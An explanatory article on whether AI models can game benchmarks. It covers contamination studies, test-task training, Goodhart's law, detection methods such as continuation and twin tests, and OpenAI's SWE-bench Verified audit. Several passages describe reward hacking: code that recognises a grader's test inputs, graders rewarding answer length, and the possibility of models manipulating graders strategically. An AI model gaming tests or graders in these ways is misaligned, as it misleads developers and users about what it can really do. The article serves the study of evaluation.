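# Can AI models game every benchmark? Memorised tests, large test suites and real-world performance

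## What is a benchmark meant to show, and what counts as gaming one?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers, companies and buyers use to compare models. Each question or task is called an item, and several benchmarks reported together are called a suite. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a groove cut in a surface served as the reference point for measuring heights. Companies now use benchmark scores to market new models, and the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Developers train models with these scores in mind, and people disagree about how far to trust the high scores that result.

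A lookup table that pairs every question on a public test with its correct answer would score 100% on that test but return nothing for any other question. If the table were extended to cover every task that anyone could set, it would still only look up answers, but it would be as useful as real ability to someone with work to do. A trained language model lies somewhere between these two tables, and much of the argument over benchmark scores is about where it lies.

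Long before language models existed, philosophers considered a larger lookup table while debating the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins with the words exchanged so far and types the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers had thought of every reply beforehand. He made a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences an hour, which gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The machine could never be built at that size, but Block's argument needed it only to be logically possible.

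Physical limits on memorisation matter when judging a real machine. Shieber's *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports a calculation that a memorising machine could pass a Turing test of a few seconds at most, given how much information space-time can hold and transmit. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson sets out an argument made by critics of thought experiments about such machines. They conclude that a program that could answer everything and was still small enough to exist would have to contain abstract concepts and some capacity to learn and reason, since nothing else would explain how it could be so small. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) quantifies the difference between memorising and reasoning with a proposed measure of intelligence, which for a table of m entries of b bits each is log₂ m divided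 by mb. A table of 1,000 answers at 100 bits each scores about 0.0001, and longer tables score lower.

These arguments apply to an open-ended conversation but not to a fixed test. Ten thousand questions with their answers, at a thousand characters apiece, take up about ten megabytes, while the parameters of a large language model (the numbers that training adjusts) can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Such a model has ample room to store the answers to a public benchmark, though not the answers to every possible task. It may also learn a procedure that works for one kind of item and little else.

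### How test material gets into a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and test material can enter in a different way at each one. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the usual sequence, which begins with pre-training. In this stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Much of that text comes from the web, which also contains benchmark questions, answer keys and forum threads about them, so these enter the training data unless someone filters them out. The presence of test items, or close copies of them, in training data is called contamination, and at this stage it can happen without anyone intending it.

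Post-training then turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests paired with good responses. People choose or commission these examples, so a developer can include thousands of new questions in the format of a well-known test without copying any of its questions. Training on the kind of task a benchmark uses is called test-task training.

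In reinforcement learning, also part of post-training, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model trained to imitate people's preferences, or a program that runs code against tests or compares a final answer with a key. A benchmark already consists of tasks and a grader, so developers can easily turn it into a training exercise or build a close imitation.

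Even when every test item is kept out of training, developers compare versions of a model on the test and keep the best one. Their choice passes some information about the test to the model, though none of its text. Choosing or changing models based on earlier scores on the same test is called adaptive reuse.

### From a sample of items to an ability

Nobody cares about the particular items on a test. They stand in for something larger, as a blood sample stands in for the patient's blood. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate the steps of this inference. The first is statistical. If f is the model, (xᵢ, yᵢ) an item with its correct answer, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, the measured error on n items is

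R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over all the items the test might have contained. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let R̂ stand in for R:

- the items are independent of the model, so that nobody has trained it on them;
- the items are independent random draws from a single distribution, meaning a range of tasks with their frequencies;
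- there are enough items for chance errors to average out.

Weaker versions of these will sometimes do. Limited reuse of a test, for example, can leave the estimate sound but make it less precise.

Satisfying all three supports a conclusion only about further items of the same sort. A claim about other benchmarks, or about a whole field of work, needs separate evidence. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from law. A high score on legal questions might reflect general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions when the relevant text is supplied, or familiarity with the patterns of common question sources. These explanations fit the scored items equally well, but they imply different performance on a real research request, where someone has to find current authority, compare sources and write a memo with citations.

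Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces the term to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. When construct validity is low, a high score may be "irrelevant or even misleading", in the words of *Measuring what Matters* (2025). Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray classifier that detected collapsed lungs with high accuracy. Researchers then found that it was recognising chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, which made it of little use for patients who had not yet been diagnosed. When they removed the images with drains from the training data, performance fell by more than 20%.

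Nobody had cheated in that case, but a useful definition of gaming has to cover it. Gaming here means raising a score without equally raising performance on the work the score stands for, whether or not anyone intends it. This makes gaming a matter of degree, so practice that adds twenty points on the test and a little real skill is partly gaming. What counts as gaming also depends on what someone claims the score shows. Drilling a model on bar-exam questions is fair preparation if the claim is that it can pass the bar exam, but it inflates the score if the claim is that the model can do a lawyer's job.

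### Four routes to an inflated score

The most familiar route to an inflated score is memorising test items. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 check by Narayanan and Kapoor, who gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model regularly solved easy problems that had appeared before 5 September 2021, but none that had appeared later. If a model has memorised a fraction c of the items and would answer a fraction p of the rest correctly, it scores c + (1 − c)p. With p at 50% and c at 30%, the score is 65%. Doubling the test with unseen items halves c and lowers the score to 57.5%. Adding items therefore helps as long as they are held out, meaning that the people who train and tune the model never have them. If the new items leak at the same rate as the old, c stays at 30% and the longer test inflates the score just as much.

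Test-task training can raise scores even when the test items are kept perfectly secret. A model that has practised on ten thousand exercises of a certain type will do well on held-out items of that type, and its score will be a fair estimate of how it does on more of them. The problem arises when someone treats the score as evidence of a wider skill. Eriksson and colleagues note that recipes for scoring well circulate online, and that developers have optimised language models for the multiple-choice format that many benchmarks share. Adding items of the same type does not solve the problem because, as Reynolds observes, more observations selected by the same narrow rule may not distinguish between competing interpretations of a score. Adding different types of task looks more promising, since a developer must then prepare for each.

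Opinion divides most sharply over what success across many different tasks shows. Some hold that a model which does well across enough of them has general ability, whatever its developer was aiming at. Others think the developer has worked for each gain separately, and that this will show on the next unfamiliar task. Nguyen quotes both judgements from the research literature. One group called GPT-4 an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence because of the breadth and depth of its performance, while another source attributed the performance of such models to "endless benchmark targeting".

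Reporting only the best of many attempts inflates a score by luck. Imagine twenty versions of a model, each able to answer exactly half of all possible items. On a 100-item test, their scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of five points. If their luck is independent, the best score will be near 59% on average, so a developer who reports only that version will overstate its ability by about nine points. Trying many prompts or settings and publishing the best result has the same effect, and outsiders can seldom check. An analysis that Eriksson and colleagues cite found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks supplied scripts for replicating the results. A larger test reduces this inflation. With 10,000 items, the standard deviation falls to half a point and the lucky gain to about one point.

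Finally, a model can earn credit from the grader without doing the task. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what an image shows, counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" earn full marks. Similarly, a model can pass a programming test with code that recognises the grader's test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. Adding more items under the same grader repeats the grader's mistake and makes the wrong score look more precise. A better grader helps, as does a second one with different weaknesses.

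### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in monetary policy in 1975, writing that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the slogan.

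| Variant | What goes wrong | Benchmark example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise | The top scorer of fifty models is partly the luckiest, and drops back on a fresh test |
| Extremal | At extreme values the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds | Score and usefulness rise together among middling models, but the last few points go to models that reproduce errors in the answer key |
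| Causal | Someone acts on the measure in a way that does not carry through to the goal | A developer drills a model in multiple-choice technique, and its knowledge of the subject stays where it was |
| Adversarial | Another party with different aims exploits the measure | A vendor who knows that buyers go by the leaderboard trains on leaked items |

The same act can be a different kind of failure depending on who relies on the score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, changing test scores is a causal failure if the teacher who changes them also relies on them, and an adversarial failure if somebody else does. Similarly, a laboratory that drills its model for a benchmark misleads itself if it believes the result, and misleads its customers if it did so to impress them.

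Graders in reinforcement learning can fail in the same ways. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. A grader trained on people's preferences may then reward length itself, and the model learns to write longer answers that are no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes this case, in which length is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. The paper considers the models it tested too weak to manipulate a grader strategically, and warns that its findings might not hold for models that can.

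How misleading a benchmark score is depends on how its errors are distributed. The measured score can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the model's true ability and ξ is the error. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a model that scores ten points above average can be expected to be five points above average in ability. The score overstates the model's lead, but the higher scorer is still the better choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that this can stop being true when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Among the very highest scorers, a higher M then goes with a lower G. Contamination might produce roughly this pattern, with slight errors for most models and very large ones for a few, although a maximum score of 100% limits their size.

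Both analyses concern a single measure. Manheim and Garrabrant say in a footnote that using several "follows similar dynamics", but they do not analyse that case. There is some reason to doubt this for a large suite, because averaging the scores may partly cancel the errors in unlike tests. The errors will not cancel if one cause, such as a shared question format or a shared source of leaked items, raises all the scores together.

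## Can a model memorise a benchmark's questions and answers?

A random string of text has no pattern, so a language model can predict one only by storing it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to measure how much a model can store. The researchers trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string 704. A model that has memorised a string can encode it in fewer than 704 bits, and the saving measures how much the model has stored. As the researchers added strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

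At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would hold about 3.6 trillion bits. A suite of a million items, each taking 1,000 bits to store, would need a billion bits, or 0.028% of the model's capacity. If each item were a thousand characters long and the model stored them uncompressed, the share would still be about 0.2%.

The trillion-parameter figure is an extrapolation, because the models in this experiment had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues also regard their estimate as a lower bound, since training may not find the most compact way to store the strings. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter, which would put the suite at 0.05% of the model's capacity. On either estimate, filling a trillion-parameter model would take billions of items, so no practical suite is too large to store. If a large suite does protect against memorising,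 the reason must be that training rewards something other than storing the items.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Each parameter holds less than four bits, which is too little to memorise all of that text. When they trained small models on web text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room. Given more text, the models memorised less and became better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a model short of room gains more from learning patterns that many passages share than from memorising the details of one. With enough text and no duplicates, the models completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen.

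### What makes a model retain an item

A single copy of a benchmark item is a tiny part of a training set of trillions of tokens, but people copy popular benchmarks all over the web. To measure the effect of repeated copies, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on text that included test items. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, removed near-duplicates, and held out 10,000 questions. They inserted the others at random points in the training text, each 4, 12, 32 or 144 times. Because the held-out and inserted questions came from the same pool, the gap in accuracy between them measures the effect of contamination. The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the widely cited Chinchilla rule.

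| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Larger models memorise more readily. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, including four copies of the test questions raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. Training on more clean text reduces the gain. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's score by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters, but at fifteen times that ratio the gain was too small to detect.

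The gain disappears because models forget. In another run, the researchers planted all the copies early and then continued training on clean text. After five more Chinchilla-sized amounts of that text, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave it no advantage. Some of the advantage remained, however, when the later text was the same 100 million tokens repeated rather than new text. Copies had the strongest effect when spread evenly through training, a weaker one when bunched near the end, and the weakest when mostly near the start.

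*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a replication that also found the effect grows with repetition and fades with further training. In the replication, questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant advantage after training on the same amount of clean text. The replicators suspect that these questions were easier to begin with.

Weight decay, a standard feature of training, partly explains this forgetting. At each step, the training program multiplies every parameter by 1 − γλ, a number slightly below 1, where γ is the learning rate and λ is a fixed setting. The direct contribution of an early update therefore shrinks with every later step and eventually approaches zero. Bordt and colleagues found that their small model forgot even faster than this calculation predicts. Applying the calculation to large models, they estimated that OLMo-7B, an open model, had probably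 forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These are rough estimates, since nobody has run the experiment at that scale. The team did test OLMo-7B directly by inserting four benchmarks four times each partway through its training. Scores rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of the gain vanished over the next 13% of the remaining training.

Forgetting takes time, though, and a model has less of it after post-training, the last stage of training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a test on a model with 7 billion parameters. One version was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every item in six mathematics and science benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one. A third version,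 trained on 1.2 million clean examples and none of the benchmark items, reached 61.2%. In this test, contamination took far fewer examples than the larger clean training run but raised the score less. The contaminated model scored only 40% on a set of competition problems it had seen three times, so having seen an item does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Paraphrases and near-copies

All of these experiments used exact copies. A model may also learn from a training example that poses the same problem in other words, called a semantic duplicate. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. For each test item,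 software retrieved the most similar passages, and a language model judged whether solving one problem would be enough to solve the other.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of CodeForces contest problems. In a hand-labelled sample, the judge had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. With hundreds of candidates per item, that error rate could produce matches for items that have no duplicate, so the team had a second model recheck the pairs that the first one flagged. The judge also missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate, and the team didn't search most of the pre-training data. Both would make the count too low. The MBPP result is not very surprising. One exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers have written many times for their own purposes.

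Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MBPP and tested it on both halves. Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the half they came from and by 2.4 points on the other half. Semantic duplicates, which are rewritten versions of the items, raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively. The exact duplicates mostly taught the model particular items, while the semantic duplicates taught it something about the kind of item. This makes the effect of semantic duplicates hard to distinguish from the effect of training on the test task.

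A further experiment used a realistic rate of contamination. The MBPP search suggested that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item. The researchers applied this rate to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, because Olmo 3's data seemed to contain no duplicates of it. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those replaced by semantic duplicates of half the MuSR items. On the other half, which had no duplicates, the contaminated versions scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because its clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training, but the other two models showed similar gaps without such a decline. Scores could therefore be inflated in this way even if a developer removed every copy of every test item.

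### How outsiders look for contamination

Developers usually check for contamination by searching their training data for text that overlaps with the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to duplicates they had confirmed, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Outsiders can rarely run such a search because few companies release their training data.

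Other methods need only the model. The simplest method checks whether the model predicts a test item unusually well, on the assumption that it predicts familiar text better. This method works for small models trained on little data, but Morris and colleagues found that it becomes no better than guessing as the training data grows. They predict the same result for the average test item with any modern model.

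An order test is more reliable within its limits. The items in a benchmark file could appear in any order, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign every order the same probability. If it consistently assigns a higher probability to the published order, it was probably trained on the file. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that this gives a valid p-value, so testers can set the false-alarm rate in advance, such as 5%. The test cannot detect paraphrases or items that appeared separately in the training data. It would have missed everything that Bordt and colleagues planted, because they scattered the questions individually.

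The most direct evidence of memorisation is a model writing out test items that weren't in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models before post-training) by giving them a few solved examples and a question, then letting them continue writing after the answer. It counted another item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, options or context, and reference answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capitals. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including the reference solutions and, in one case, a typo from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

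False alarms are unlikely under such a strict rule, but they can happen. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, because the benchmark is built from pairs of nearly identical sentences and a model given one can easily produce the other. Missed cases are a bigger problem. A model may have memorised an item without reproducing it in response to that particular prompt, so a result of zero doesn't prove that the model has memorised nothing from the benchmark.

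The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

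ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted score is best read as a lower limit, because a model may be able to solve an item that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, ERNIE's score dropped from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the items still counted, so it answered about 86% of those correctly. The continuation test cannot show whether ERNIE had memorised many of those items too, undetected, or could do most of the arithmetic anyway.

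### Newly written twins

Comparing a model's scores on a benchmark and on a new one of the same kind and difficulty can help to show whether it has memorised the first. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private. If the two sets were equally hard, a model that had merely memorised GSM8K would do much worse on GSM1k, so the team worked to match the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

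The largest drop in score on the new problems was about 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of those from the French company Mistral scored lower at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that memorising was part of the cause. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 points, but it still solved over half of the new problems.

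Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading developers' models did better because a sufficiently strong model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the test. They think this is a more likely explanation than careful filtering of the training data. Mistral's largest model showed no drop although its smaller ones did, and it would be odd for a company to keep the test out of only one model's training.

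Newer twin tests on harder material are less reassuring. *VeRA* (2026) generated new versions of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, by changing the inputs but keeping the same computation. All 16 models did worse on the new versions of the 2024 problems, with accuracy falling by an average of 14.2 points. Changing the inputs can also make a problem harder, so the researchers did the same to a similarly difficult but less widely used benchmark. Accuracy fell by 13.2 points more on the AIME than on this control. The AIME drop was also twice as large for the older competition year, as would be expected if the models were relying on familiarity with the problems.

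Coding agents show drops of similar size. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. This comparison has no control, so some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Kimi-K3.1-Pro showed more specific signs of recall on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On 9 of 63 tasks, an automatic judge found it stating rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with one for its predecessor.

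An easier way to make a twin test is to reword the published items. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested this method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Comparing scores on the original and reworded items caught between 62% and 75% of the models that had trained on the originals. It raised no false alarm on two clean models, though two are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. It caught none of the eight models that had trained on the reworded items, since they scored at least as well on those as on the originals. Rewording can also change an item's difficulty. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower after rewording, so testers need to subtract a clean model's drop from that of the model they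 are testing.

Xiao and Cheng then compared 47 public models from families such as Llama 2 and 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5. The order hardly changed when they ranked the models on reworded items instead of the originals. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. If every model has gained about the same amount from contamination, a leaderboard can still rank them correctly while overstating what all of them can do. The order can be wrong if one model has gained far more than its rivals, as ERNIE's fall from first to last shows. Similar inflation across models doesn't stop a buyer from comparing them, but it can make a model look good enough for a job when it isn't.

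### The SWE-bench Verified audit

An audit in February 2026 showed that memorised items can raise a benchmark's scores while faulty items lower them. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and the code from before the repair, then writes a fix. The fix counts only if it passes hidden tests, which check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. By early 2026 the top score had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

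In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the task did not specify. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.
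- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model often failed, so these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. There were about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that models had already reached. Flaws of this kind make models look worse at programming than they are.

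OpenAI also found evidence of contamination, which makes models look better. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software project had added this parameter in about version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

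OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 had the official solutions, so a separate judge checked that its prompts hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix exactly from a short hint. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the lines that another fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from only the task's ID number.

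All three models had therefore seen at least some of the problems or solutions, but OpenAI did not report how many, or how much this raised their scores. Some of what the models remember comes from the projects themselves, which are public and widely used. A working programmer might also know when a particular parameter was added. That knowledge would help with real work on the same project, but not with an unfamiliar one.

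The flawed tests and the contamination make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the problem doesn't state, a model has little chance of passing unless it remembers the repair. Correcting the tests would raise some scores and removing the contamination would lower others, so the audit can't show whether a given model's published score was too high or too low. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and called for more privately written tests. It found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too when it probed models, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

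## Does training for one kind of test improve other work?

Developers can train a model on the kind of task a test uses without using leaked test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes 1,535 training tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line, as Terminal-Bench requires. The researchers compared these tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact copies, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. This comparison checks for contamination, but it doesn't show whether practice on one kind of task makes a model better at anything else.

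Few people would call such practice cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, point out that people want a model to answer questions and solve problems, not just predict text, so developers have good reason to bring training closer to use. They compare test-task training to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude arrived better prepared, and the organisers let everyone do it. But the practice spoils comparisons. If only one of two models has prepared for a test, the gap between their scores reflects both ability and preparation, and a buyer with different work in mind can't tell how much is due to each.

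### Giving every model the same practice

To separate the two, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to report practices that could amount to training on the test task. Some developers had added instruction examples to pre-training or rewritten text as questions and answers. Others had chosen their mix of training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

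The researchers estimated the computation used to train each model, C, and fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is the model's accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point on the log scale where scores begin to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ measures how far newer models lead older ones at equal computation. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

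They then fine-tuned every model, training it further on a smaller set of examples: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones much less. Afterwards, θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both tests. Models trained with more computation still scored higher, so fine-tuning had not simply raised every model to the same score.

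The team also created the gap on purpose by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies gained a slightly larger lead than the newer models had shown. When the team then trained both groups further, the lead disappeared.

The researchers also changed the format of the questions. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead on either test in this format. When the researchers instead listed the four options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large lead. Converting MMLU to the cloze format removed their lead on that test. Most of the newer models' advantage on MMLU therefore came from skill with multiple-choice questions, and they didn't necessarily know more.

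GSM8K results are harder to interpret, because practice on 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach school mathematics, which the test is meant to measure. The adjustment shows that older models could gain the same advantage with a little extra training, but it doesn't show that the advantage was worthless. Newer models also kept a practical benefit after the adjustment. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, for similar training computation, and the smaller model costs much less to run.

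Preparation had a large effect on rankings. After the adjustment, models moved an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved 21. When Xiao and Cheng reworded test items to remove the effect of contamination, no model moved more than three places. The two studies used different models and tests, but they suggest that uneven preparation can change rankings more than leaked test items do.

Test preparation also affects claims that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. On MMLU, older models scored no better than guessing until their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. After practice on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, one-seventeenth as many. Some of the apparently sudden gain in knowledge may have been larger models learning to handle the test's format.

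Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training set, which produced 1,464 versions, and checked how well the benchmarks agreed about which models were better. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time on average before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

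Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from uneven preparation, which fits the idea that their scores share a common factor. The choice of benchmarks may have contributed to this result, since the researchers left out six on which fine-tuning had odd effects, for example failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

The adjusted rankings show which model would do best after task-specific training, which is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune one. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt acknowledge that companies using a model without fine-tuning it need the unadjusted score. The method also requires suitable practice material, which may be unavailable if a developer trained on private data.

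### Seven coding models trained for SWE-bench

These experiments measured models on the kind of test they had been trained for. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such training also helps with related work. The researchers, most of them at the software company JetBrains, studied seven publicly available models that other groups had fine-tuned to fix bugs like those in SWE-bench. Six were based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, and the seventh was based on Qwen3-32B.

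The researchers built new tests from Django, a Python framework for making websites. Django supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so any general improvement in working with a codebase ought to show up there. They selected 359 methods, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, and set three tasks for each:

- generation, in which the model writes the method from a description;
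- completion, in which it sees the first half and writes the rest;
- repair, in which it finds and fixes a broken method, using the error report.

The team ran Django's own tests to check whether the code worked. The team also used 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming puzzles. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost compared with the model it started from.

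| Fine-tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
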